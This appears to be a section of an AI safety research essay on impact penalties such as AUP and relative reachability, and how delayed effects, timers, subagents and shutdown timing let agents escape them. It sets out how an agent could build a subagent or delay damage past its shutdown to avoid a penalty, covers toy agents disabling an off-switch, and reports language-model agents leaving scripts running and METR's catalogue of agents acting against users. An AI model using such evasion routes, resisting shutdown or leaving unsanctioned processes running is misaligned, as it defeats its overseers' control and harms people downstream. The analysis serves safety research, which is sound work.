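### Penalizing actions that don't help the task

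To counter impact shunting, Turner adds a test he calls intent verification. An agent working toward a goal should take only actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The designer therefore penalizes every action, other than the no-op, that fails to increase the agent's attainable utility for its own task.

Turner proposed the test to counter several tactics. In another of these, the agent builds a device that detects which utility function is being maximized and displays matching observations, so that the agent's attainable utilities never seem to change. Building the device takes at least one action that doesn't advance the task, as does fitting a timer to a valve, and Turner expected the test to catch such actions.

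This depends on the actions being small. If a single action is as coarse as going to the store and buying food, the agent can bundle a useless step with useful ones. For that case, Turner suggested restricting the agent to the actions it would choose without an impact penalty. The agent would follow that plan until the plan's impact became too large.

Neither version catches the robot opening the valve on the long pipe. This helps with the delivery, so it passes the original test. It also passes the stricter one, because both valves drain the route equally fast and a robot without an impact penalty would have no reason to prefer either. The penalty then leads the robot to choose the slower flood. Intent verification should work fairly well against steps that only delay a side effect, but it does little when the step that helps with the task also causes the delay.

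The test also allows the robot to wait for the end of the epoch, because waiting is a no-op and no-ops are exempt. Yet it would penalize some actions a designer might want, such as putting up a warning sign before opening the valve. Turner accepted that the test might be too strict, but preferred that to one that was too lax. He left open whether some bad behavior could escape both the impact penalty and intent verification, and the long pipe appears to be an example.

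### Promising to shut down an agent that resumes

For the waiting problem, Turner considered having the people in charge promise to shut the agent down if it starts acting again after doing nothing for a long time. Any action after a long pause would then make shutdown much more likely, so the agent would receive a large penalty for it. Turner raised the idea as one possible position and asked how far anyone could trust it.

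The agent would have to believe the promise, and people would have to notice the pause. But the main difficulty is deciding what counts as idle. The robot could sweep the floor and deliver other crates for 70 steps, then open the valve at step 71, without ever being idle. Waiting can also be sensible, and the agent in Beware of Dog would have looked idle while it stayed out of the dog's way. Once an agent has paused for too long, even sensibly, the promise gives it a reason never to start again.

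Like disapproval in general, the threat has little force against an agent that expects to be off soon anyway.

Turner thought that an agent wary of disapproval would do small bad things only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. Late effects nearly meet that condition. When the storeroom floods after the robot has stopped, people may well find out who opened the valve, but too late for anything they do to have mattered to the robot's choice.

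### What keeps going after the agent stops

An effect can arrive after shutdown only if something continues without the agent. Often this is a physical process that needs no instructions, such as water running through an open valve or a slow leak rusting a steel beam. Automated operations, such as timers, scheduled computer jobs and production lines, need power and perhaps some maintenance, but they can run for years. An agent can also leave work to others, including people who follow its instructions and AI systems it has built.

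Turner wanted his penalty to be safe if someone suddenly switched the agent off. He argued that an agent that is off influences the world about as much as one on standby, and that the long-term penalty already assumes the agent does nothing for a long time after each action. But he noticed that an agent's operations don't necessarily shut down when the agent does. He left open whether this is a problem in practice, and whether anyone should expect an impact measure to solve it.

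For such operations, however, the difference between standby and shutdown matters. Suppose the robot starts a pump that will make a tank overflow shortly after the end of the epoch unless somebody turns it off. A robot on standby could wake up and do this, and the calculation of what the robot could still achieve includes that option, so starting the pump hardly changes the result. But if someone has unexpectedly switched the robot off, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

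The penalty would also depend on whether the robot expects someone to switch it on again. If it does, a tank that has overflowed in the meantime could limit what the robot can achieve later, so the penalty might include some of the damage. Turner said he didn't yet know how an agent would reason about reactivation.

### Successors and subagents

Turner argued that successors need no special rule. His penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame for an effect, so creating a powerful successor should have about as much impact as being one. Stuart Armstrong gave counterexamples to this sort of claim in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

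In Armstrong's grid world, an agent A can assemble three pieces into another robot, the subagent. A earns its reward when either robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and A's attainable utility for that goal depends on the soonest A could get a robot there.

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero whenever A does nothing, whatever the subagent is doing. A penalty can therefore arise only while A builds the subagent, and A can avoid that too by programming the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns and to act without restriction after that. When A activates the subagent, A can still reach the red button as quickly as before, because the subagent won't get in the way during the period the penalty covers. After those two turns, the subagent acts while A does nothing and incurs no penalty.

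Those two idle turns are a small case of impact shunting, since the subagent stays still just long enough for the penalty window to close. Armstrong also considers penalties that simulate a longer stretch under some fixed policy. A can get around these by programming the subagent to preserve A's abilities while A follows that policy and to ignore them once A does anything else. This fails if the simulated policy is to do nothing, because A's real behavior then matches the simulated behavior, so the subagent can't tell them apart and never becomes completely free.

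With the initial baseline, A gets less freedom but can still gain from a subagent. In one layout, the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, A has to take a long detour, because standing near the red button makes A better able to press it. A subagent can take the short route without a penalty, since its position doesn't change how soon A could reach the red button.

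For this to work, A must not be able to give the subagent orders. If A could tell the subagent to step onto the red button, the subagent's position would count toward what A can achieve. So A avoids the penalty by giving up some control. If the penalty is on losses of ability instead, A benefits from a subagent that obeys A. If the penalty counts both gains and losses, A needs a subagent that obeys orders but always stays far enough from the red button that A's ability never rises above the baseline.

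Some restrictions remain. If the shorter route crossed the red button, A's attainable utility would rise as the subagent approached the button, because A could just wait for the subagent to press it. Armstrong describes this as weakening a rule against having the power to do something into a rule against doing it. Even the weaker rule covers only what happens inside the window, so it doesn't cover late effects.

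Armstrong objects that a designer who wanted to count the subagent's abilities as A's own would first have to define what a subagent is. The robot on the short path could have no brain and simply go straight ahead. It could even be a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a robot with fixed programming can't turn either.

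Rules written for successors have the same limit. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) requires an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems. This requirement would cover a subagent, and perhaps a scheduled job, but not a boulder, which has no off-switch.

Armstrong concludes that whenever a penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. Shutdown restricts those actions completely. If people are going to switch the agent off anyway, it can leave a process running without any of the careful programming that A needed.

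His examples are small grids with one auxiliary goal, and he accepts that a large set of goals would put many more constraints on a subagent. He still thinks a capable agent could manage, partly because the subagent only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. The examples also depend on a reward that counts what the subagent does. If only A's own arrival at the blue button earned the reward, A would have far less reason to build a subagent.

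### Processes that language-model agents have left running

Language-model agents that write and run code sometimes leave processes running after a task is over. None of the reports below mentions an impact penalty, so they can't show whether a penalty would lead an agent to delay harm. They are evidence of how work continues after the agent that started it has stopped.

Several cases come from faults in the software around the model. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three command-line coding agents could stop tasks they had started. In Claude Code, the stop tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the process properly. Gemini CLI could list its background processes but had no tool to stop them. Each program behaved the same way in all five runs.

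Users have reported similar faults. In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a bug report on a September 2025 version of the code editor Cursor, a user pressed the button that stops the agent and found that a process the agent had started was still running. The user points out that two builds could then run at once on the same code. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* describes a fault in Google's coding tool Antigravity. A set of tests finished in about 10 seconds, but the tool still showed the task as running, the stop button did nothing, and leftover processes kept using the processor. Nothing in either report suggests that the agent left the processes behind on purpose.

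In other cases, the product's makers intended the work to continue. Anthropic's *agent view*, a documentation page for Claude Code, describes background sessions that keep running with no terminal attached, so a user can leave and return later. The voice assistant in *Richard* (2026) continues its background tasks after the user ends a session. The user can cancel a task, but this doesn't undo changes the task has already made in outside services. Killing any leftover process likewise prevents further effects but leaves the earlier ones in place.

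The language-model agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) had more of a choice. They had email accounts, unrestricted command-line access and a virtual machine each, and twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for ways to make them fail. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and then monitor that file, hoping that each check would change the file and trap Ash in a loop. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.

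The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and that the scripts would be hard to stop later. But it didn't stop the two scripts already running, and it offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In another attempt, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other's messages. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. After about an hour, the agents stopped the jobs that relayed their messages, without anyone telling them to.

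The researchers were trying to cause loops, so these results don't show how often loops occur in ordinary use. When asked to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash checked for about three minutes and correctly stopped. The agents rarely scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to.

Nothing in the account suggests that Ash gained anything from leaving the scripts running. It carried out the request and didn't plan for an end. Even so, AUP might have done little to prevent Ash from leaving them running. Ash could have stopped the scripts at any time while it was running, so they would barely have changed what it could achieve. If one of them had added 10 kilobytes per second to a log, it would have filled the agent's 20-gigabyte disk in about 23 days, after the two-week experiment was over.

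Deliberate cases are harder to assess. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, catalogued 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 2026). It graded each incident by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed, but not by what the agent left running, so the catalogue doesn't show how often agents leave processes behind on purpose.

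Some of the incidents were nearly as severe as what it would take for an agent to start a minimal rogue deployment, an AI system running without its operators' permission. METR judged that the agents had shown nowhere near the ability to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The incidents come from its report on February and March 2026, before companies released the current generation of models, and METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

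## Simulating inaction to catch delayed effects

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects because it includes the results of the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the robot opens a valve that it could close again but won't, and the water needs four steps to reach the storeroom. Leaving aside the robot's own movements, the comparison looks like this:

| Steps after opening | Actual state | Stepwise baseline | Difference |
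|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve open, storeroom dry | Valve closed, storeroom dry | The valve |
| 2 | Valve open, storeroom dry | Valve open, storeroom dry | None |
| 3 | Valve open, storeroom dry | Valve open, storeroom dry | None |
| 4 | Valve open, storeroom flooded | Valve open, storeroom flooded | None |

From the second step on, the baseline starts from a state in which the valve is already open, so the same water is on its way in both columns, and the flood is part of the baseline when it arrives. Only the open valve at the first step can produce a penalty, and the robot could close it one step later. With relative reachability and γᵣ = 0.99, that extra step lowers the reachability of any state by at most 0.01. With γᵣ = 1, the extra step doesn't lower reachability, so the robot can flood the storeroom without a penalty.

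### Comparing two simulated futures

To catch the flood, the agent can run two inaction rollouts after each action, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. It takes no further action in either rollout, so the two futures differ by a single action. Naiff and Goel compare one action followed by τ − 1 no-ops with τ no-ops in a row.

When the robot opens the valve, the storeroom floods in the rollout from the actual state but not in the rollout from the baseline. The robot therefore incurs the penalty for the flood at that step, four steps before any water arrives. One step later, both rollouts start with the valve open and include the flood, so the robot doesn't incur the penalty again.

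This timing helps with late effects. Suppose someone will switch the robot off after three steps. A penalty that applies only when damage appears would never apply to this flood, but a simulation can continue to step four and beyond. This works only if the simulation leaves out the shutdown. If it includes the shutdown, attainable utility is zero in both futures, so the flood makes no difference to the comparison. Turner's 2018 failsafe covers this case when the agent is certain it will be off.

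The two simulations also need the same random events. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. If the person breaks the vase in one simulation but not in the other, the difference looks like an effect of the agent's action even though it happened by chance. They suggest comparing futures with the same random events, but see no clear way to do this outside a simulator.

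The agent also has to know what happens when it does nothing (a no-op). Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the no-op to compute the initial and stepwise baselines in the relative reachability experiments. In the 2020 experiments, the agents learned the outcomes of no-ops from experience and assumed that nothing changes in any state where they had not yet tried one. That worked in those grid worlds, but a robot that had never waited beside an open valve would wrongly predict that the storeroom stays dry if it does nothing.

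Some recent penalties use only the one-step comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and subtracts the value of a no-op from the value of the action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents AUP in the same one-step form. Neither formula includes a rollout, so neither covers the valve that the robot could close but won't.

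### What happens if the agent stops now

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A rollout from the actual state therefore also predicts what would happen if someone switched the agent off immediately after its latest action.

Turner had asked for this in 2018, calling it "shutdown-safe". A shutdown-safe penalty is large for any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. People may want to switch an agent off at any moment, which is difficult if its plan is harmless only once completed. Such a plan is also more likely to go wrong if a single step fails, as in Turner's example of juggling bombs, which is low-impact only if the juggler is good.

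Inaction rollouts apply this test at every step. If the robot opens the valve and intends to close it ten steps later, but the flood would arrive after eight, the plan is bad because the robot acts too late. If the flood would arrive after twelve, completing the plan does no harm, but the robot still incurs the penalty for the flood because someone might cut its power before it closes the valve.

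The protection extends only as far as the simulation, because the penalty is calculated as if the robot were on standby and could act again later. If the agent compares the two futures at step 9 and the flood would arrive at step 12, the calculation assumes the robot could still wake up and close the valve, so the two futures look almost equally good. If the robot is in fact shut down permanently, a single comparison at step 9 catches the damage only if it has happened or become unavoidable by then.

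Doing nothing can also differ physically from being switched off. A robot arm that does nothing may keep holding a crate in the air, whereas one that loses power may drop it. For software, Naiff and Goel suggest that doing nothing could mean outputting an empty string. A language-model agent that does this leaves its scheduled jobs running, so a rollout could show what they do next, but only if the simulation includes the computer they run on.

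### One future step or all of them

In the 2019 version of AUP, Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step. This misses damage that the agent could still prevent at that step and damage that has already faded. For example, if the storeroom floods at step 3 and is dry again by step 9, a comparison at step 9 finds the storeroom dry in both rollouts.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every future step instead. Let s₀ be the state where a rollout starts and s₁, s₂ and so on the states after each further no-op. If V(s) is what the agent could achieve on one auxiliary goal from state s, the rollout value is

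RV(s₀) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

For relative reachability, V(s) is the reachability of one particular state from s. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so RV is a weighted average of V over the whole rollout. The penalty for each goal is based on the difference between the rollout values from the baseline and from the actual state, and either counts only losses or uses the absolute value.

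The rollout has no last step, but its weights shrink. The total weight from step K onwards is

(1 − γ) · (γᴷ + γᴷ⁺¹ + …) = γᴷ

| Discount factor | From step 10 | From step 100 | From step 500 | From step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With γ = 0.99, damage that appears at step 500 and lasts forever therefore counts for less than 1 percent of the same damage now. Suppose the robot with the closable valve again chooses between the drained route, with a return of 1.0, and the long route, with a return of 0.9, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If the flood destroys all auxiliary value at step d, the robot loses a fraction γᵈ of its discounted auxiliary value. It takes the long route if the flood would come within 160 steps and opens the valve if the flood would come later.

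If nobody can close the valve, the sum penalizes distant floods more heavily. The robot's prospects are already worse at every step of the rollout before the flood, and these earlier losses bring the total to γᵈ · [1 + (1 − γ)d] if the auxiliary values have the same discount factor. A flood 100 steps away then counts for 0.73 instead of 0.37, and the robot opens the valve only if the flood is at least about 300 steps away.

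In the paper, γ is also the discount factor for the task reward, which removes one reason for delay. For the robot that earns its reward from the flood itself, using a timer to delay the flood by d steps multiplies both the reward and the penalty by γᵈ, so the delay can't turn a loss into a gain. The robot does best to flood the storeroom at once if the penalty is smaller than the reward, and to leave the valve alone if the penalty is larger. The shared discount factor doesn't remove the incentive to delay when the flood is a by-product, because the robot gets the benefit of the shorter route immediately and only the penalty shrinks with the delay.

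Averaging can also let an early gain cancel a late loss. Suppose the robot can normally achieve 0.5 on the auxiliary goal of getting crates into the storeroom. With the valve open, the drained route raises this to 0.8 until the flood arrives at step 100, and then it falls to 0. With γ = 0.99, the early gain adds 0.19 to the rollout value and the late loss subtracts 0.18. The penalty for this goal is then almost zero if it uses the absolute value of the difference, and exactly zero if it counts only losses. A designer could avoid this by taking the absolute value, or the loss, at each step of the rollout before averaging.

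Giving distant steps more weight creates another problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so even a harmless action leads to a state very different from the baseline. A longer rollout gives these differences more time to grow. The agent then receives a large penalty for almost everything it does, and the designer has to choose between an idle agent and a penalty too weak to prevent real damage.

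### The recursion for the sum

An agent can't add up infinitely many terms directly, but it can compute the sum step by step. Write I(s) for the state one no-op after s. In the formula for RV, everything after the first term is γ times the same sum started one step later. It follows that

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

The recursion printed in the paper is different:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))]

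In the printed recursion, the factor 1 − γ also multiplies the second term, which is an error. If nothing in the world changes and V is 1 at every step, the weighted average must also be 1. The derived recursion gives 1, while the printed one gives about 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

The error would matter most for delayed effects. The printed recursion multiplies the weight by γ(1 − γ), or 0.0099, at each further step, instead of by 0.99. A flood four steps away would get about a hundred-millionth of the weight given to the present.

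The paper also gives a recursion for a simpler penalty, unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. The printed version has the same extra factor, and it adds the reachability R where the sum requires 1 − R. If d is the penalty now and d′ is the penalty one no-op later, the correct form is

d = (1 − γ) · (1 − R) + γ · d′

The published results aren't enough to determine which version the code used. None of the paper's main grid worlds rewards the agent for an action whose damage comes later, and the researchers tuned the penalty's weight separately for each environment, which could compensate for a difference in scale. Both recursions assume that a no-op has only one possible outcome. As implemented, the off-switch environment violated this assumption, so the paper has no result for the stepwise baseline there.

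### The 2019 grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested rollouts in five small grid worlds. In Options, the agent should reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner. In Damage, it should reach the goal without bumping into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, someone will switch the agent off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. In Offset, the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, and in Interference, it should not stop a pallet on its way to a person.

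These experiments used 30 random auxiliary goals, rollouts up to step 9 and episodes of at most 20 steps. A learning agent estimated the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, and most of the planning agents reused these estimates. An agent earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points from its score for a side effect, but did not show the agent this deduction.

In this table, "full AUP" has the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on both gains and losses:

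| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with the initial baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with a penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
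| Relative reachability with the initial baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

An agent passes if it completes the task without the side effect. The exception is Correction, where the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the off-switch, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

AUP without rollouts failed only Correction. The paper explains why using a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 per step while the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, this goal is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with γ = 0.996. If it does nothing at the first step, an agent pursuing the goal would disable the switch at the second, so in the paper's calculation the goal is still worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with actual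 shutdown, where the goal is worth 0, the penalty would be 250.

The one-step figure should arguably be even lower. The agent is on at the first step whichever action it picks, so by the paper's definition of the reward both values are 250 and the penalty is 0. Either way, the penalty is far too small to matter. Once divided by the scale term and multiplied by λ = 0.67, a penalty of 1 reduces the agent's reward by about 0.003, while reaching the goal earns 1.

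With rollouts, the simulation from the baseline continues past the second step, where the agent is off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is roughly the full 0.67. The agent would lose about another 0.67 for ending the episode at the goal. Together these losses outweigh the reward, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

Rollout length didn't affect the results as long as the rollouts included the relevant events. In Correction, the relevant event came after two steps. AUP without rollouts passed the other four environments, so only one of the five showed any benefit from simulating inaction. No environment tested damage after step 9, and no score could include damage after the episode ended. The experiments are good evidence that a rollout fixes the one-step comparison when the effect occurs during the rollout, but they provide no evidence about late effects.

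### The open door

A rollout can penalize the agent for delayed damage without giving it any reason to prevent that damage. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that has to go from a house to a store and must open the door to get out. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase inside, but it can take an extra step to close the door.

When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state, because the agent does nothing further and the door stays open. In the rollout from the baseline, the agent is still inside with the door shut, and the vase survives. The agent is therefore penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the stepwise baseline is to do nothing in front of the open door. The vase breaks in that rollout too, so walking away adds no penalty.

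Suppose that reaching the store is worth 1, the extra step costs 0.01 and a broken vase costs 0.3. The agent's total is then:

| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, no rollouts, losses only | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stepwise baseline, rollouts, losses only | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Stepwise baseline, rollouts, gains and losses | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Initial baseline, no rollouts | 0.70 | 0.99 |

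With the stepwise baseline, the agent always does better by leaving the door open. The third row is the worst because saving a vase that would break by default counts as an impact, so the agent incurs a second penalty. A large enough penalty on opening the door can still keep the agent at home, but then the agent also gives up a harmless trip to the store.

The same problem affects an agent that finds out about a side effect too late. If the robot learns that the valve leads to the storeroom only after opening it, the flood is already part of the stepwise baseline, and the robot has no reason to go back. The AI researcher Adam Gleave proposed a higher-stakes case in which an agent has nearly finished a nuclear power plant but has not yet added the safety features. If the agent does nothing more, the plant will start up and release radiation. Under the stepwise baseline, that release is the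 default outcome, and preventing it can count as a large impact.

### Undoing harm and undoing good results

The initial baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never opened the door and the vase stays whole. The agent therefore incurs a penalty if the vase breaks, which it can avoid by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial baseline for this reason.

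However, without a rollout this penalty applies only when the damage appears, and only while the agent is running. If a flood arrives at step d of an episode that ends at step h, and the agent loses p at every step from then on, its discounted loss is

p · (γᵈ − γʰ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 100 steps, a flood at step 90 reduces the agent's return by less than a tenth of what it would if the episode never ended. A flood at step 100 or later doesn't reduce it at all. Similarly, if the wind comes after the agent has reached the store and the episode has ended, the vase is still intact at the last comparison. The 2020 paper addresses this by giving the final state a value for future tasks.

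The stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize damage that will arrive after the agent has stopped, but it gives the agent no reason to prevent that damage once it is under way. The initial baseline does provide such a reason, but only for damage that arrives before the agent stops.

The initial baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo good results, as when the agent put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. This behavior is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues found that undiscounted relative reachability didn't produce offsetting when it penalized only losses, because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty to begin with. Every penalty that also counted gains did produce it. None of the agents with the stepwise baseline put the vase back.

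Closing the door is offsetting too, since it undoes the agent's earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should not undo saving the vase, because that was the purpose of the task. A baseline doesn't contain this information, so they propose putting it in the task reward. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is whole, and not only once for lifting it off the belt, it loses more reward by putting the vase back than it avoids in penalties.

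Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this proposal. First, a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough that the agent pursues the rewarded states and ignores their side effects. Second, many tasks are never complete. Third, an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown, which is a serious problem if people intend to switch it off on delivery. They suggest using a causal model of the environment to stop the agent from interfering with the consequences of reaching its goal while leaving it free to undo other effects, but they have no general version for tasks without a clear goal state.

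Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares the whole plan with τ steps of inaction. A plan that leaves the door open is penalized if the wind breaks the vase within τ steps, but a plan that closes the door on the way out has no penalty for the vase. The agent can undo its recent changes but has no reason to reverse ones it made long ago, which people may have come to rely on. Damage after the τ steps still isn't counted, though a designer could count more of it by continuing both simulations with no-ops after the plan ends.

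The compromise works only if the agent sticks to its plan. If it made a new plan once outside, the new comparison would start with the door already open and the vase about to break, so closing the door would again have no advantage. Turner noted in 2018 that penalizing a whole plan at once makes an agent's choices inconsistent over time, and preferred to penalize each action separately.

Rollouts can also reintroduce offsetting in another form. Turner describes a device that takes the vase off the belt when the agent presses a button and later puts it back. The agent presses the button and collects the reward. If it compares the two rollouts only at a single step after the vase has broken in both, they look the same and pressing the button incurs no penalty. Comparing them at every step would at least include the period when the vase was off the belt.

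### Objections to inaction as the standard

A rollout is informative only if doing nothing is sensible to simulate. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, it leaves the ground and then does nothing, so it can't prepare for its landing and incurs a penalty for a crash that its real plan would avoid. The agent in Beware of Dog waited until the end of its plan for a similar reason.

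A baseline in which the agent does nothing can also be disastrous. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would spill it anyway. The initial baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. A baseline of following the road would be better, but a designer would need to find an equivalent safe default for every task.

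Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing no-ops in the simulation from the actual state with the agent's current policy, meaning whatever it would really do next. The jumping agent would then land properly. In the door example, the agent would incur a penalty for opening the door only if it was going to walk away without closing it. This solves the main problem with the stepwise baseline in that example, as long as the agent decides whether it will close the door before opening it and doesn't change its mind.

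But a rollout of the agent's own policy would not show what happens if someone switches the agent off. Suppose the robot plans to open the valve and close it 50 steps later, just before the flood. The rollout shows a dry storeroom. If someone cuts the power after 20 steps, the storeroom floods, and the robot will have incurred no penalty for that risk. To cover both cases, a designer could simulate the robot's policy up to each of several possible shutdown times, followed by no-ops. The penalty would then depend on how likely the designer considers each shutdown time and how far the simulation continues after it.

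## Giving the final state a value of its own

With the initial baseline, the penalty stops when the episode does, so a robot that finishes before the flood incurs no penalty for it. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed giving the final state a value of its own: the agent earns an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks. Nobody resets the world between tasks, so a vase broken now will still be broken when someone wants to put flowers in it.

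Krakovna explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Side effects matter, she said, because people will want other things done in the same environment, and the designer doesn't yet know which. A broken vase wouldn't matter in a throwaway environment. On this view, the designer has to define only the possible later tasks, which determine what counts as a side effect.

### The reward and the algorithm

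The extra reward in state s is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ]

Each later task i is to reach one particular state of the world, which earns 1 and ends that task. Its value is the reachability of that state from s, with N again the number of steps needed and γ in place of γᵣ. With γ = 0.99, a task 10 steps away has a value of 0.90. F(i) is the probability of task i, and the paper makes every state equally likely as a goal. β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one. (It is unrelated to the β in the shutdown calculation.)

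D(s) is 1 if s is a terminal state and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues treat γ as the probability that the current task continues, so a new task replaces it with probability 1 − γ at each step. At a terminal state, the current task ends and a new one is certain to follow.

To compute the reward, the agent repeats these steps throughout the episode:

1. It draws a possible later task at random.
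2. Starting from the current state, it simulates the best policy for that task for at most T_max steps.
3. It records γⁿ if the simulation reaches the goal after n steps, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It averages the results over several draws and multiplies the average by βD(s).
5. It adds this to the task reward. Unless the state is terminal, it then takes its next real action.

The paper's pseudocode discounts from the start of the episode, which would discount the final state twice. The calculations below use the formula, which discounts from the start of the later task.

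The later tasks are hypothetical, so it doesn't matter whether the agent will be running to do them. A robot that expects to be switched off on delivery can calculate the same values as one that expects to run forever. This avoids the problem in AUP where expecting shutdown lowers the penalty.

In this form, the method has the same fault as the starting-state baseline. The agent takes the sushi away from the customer, in this case so that later tasks that need the dish remain possible. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. To prevent it, they add a reference agent that follows the initial baseline. Both agents attempt the later task in simulation, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. The real agent earns the reward only when both have finished, so it gains nothing from saving a dish that would be gone by default.

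In a deterministic environment, the value of each later task is then the smaller of the two agents' values. This creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a penalty on losses.

### Why the total weight doesn't depend on when the task ends

Suppose the task ends at step T. Each state before the end has a weight of 1 − γ and the final state has a weight of 1, all discounted from the start. The total is

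β · [(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + γᵀ] = β · [(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ] = β

With γ = 0.99, the weight divides as follows, as a share of β:

| Task ends at step | States before the end | Final state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.904 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |

An agent that leaves every later task as achievable as it was therefore collects the same extra reward whether it finishes early, late or never. Finishing itself carries no penalty, whereas the AUP agents that ended the episode at the goal were left with 1 − λ.

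Lasting damage that appears at step d also has a total weight of γᵈ, no matter when after step d the episode ends. For a flood at step 90 of a 100-step episode, this weight is 0.40, about ten times what it would be if the final state had only the ordinary weight of 1 − γ.

The method is independent of the horizon only in this sense. It still gives a later flood less weight than an earlier one, and it counts events after the final state only if they change the value of a later task.

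### A flood that is slower than the next task

The paper doesn't discuss a flood that arrives after the episode, but its formula can be applied to one. Suppose the robot opens the valve and delivers the crate almost immediately, so that nearly all the weight is on the final state, and the storeroom floods m steps after delivery. A later task that needs the dry storeroom and takes n steps is still possible if n is less than m, so its value is γⁿ, the same as if the valve had stayed shut. If n is m or more, its value is zero.

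Let there be 20 equally likely later tasks, all of which need the dry storeroom, and let them take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 steps. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the robot compares a return of 1.0 minus the lost extra reward with 0.9 for the long route:

| Steps from delivery to flood (m) | Extra reward lost | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | Long route |
| 10 | 0.24 | Long route |
| 15 | 0.13 | Long route |
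| 20 | 0.02 | Opens the valve |
| 21 or more | 0 | Opens the valve |

If the flood is slow enough that every later task on the list could be finished first, it does not reduce the robot's reward at any value of β, even though the storeroom will be permanently under water. The algorithm also stops each simulated task after T_max steps, so nothing that happens more than T_max steps after the end can affect the reward.

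I have assumed that the later tasks concern only the storeroom. If every state of the world is a possible goal, as in the paper, a robot that opens the valve and can't shut it again also loses all the goals in which the valve is shut. That would discourage it from opening the valve, but the loss would be the same if the water ran harmlessly into a ditch. If the valve can be shut, this protection mostly disappears, because the best policy for a later task would shut it in time. But the next user of the building may not know that the valve is open.

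The final state's large weight also gives the robot a reason to finish before the damage limits what it can do. If it is still working when the flood comes, it loses extra reward at every step from then on, but it loses none if it finishes 21 steps before the flood.

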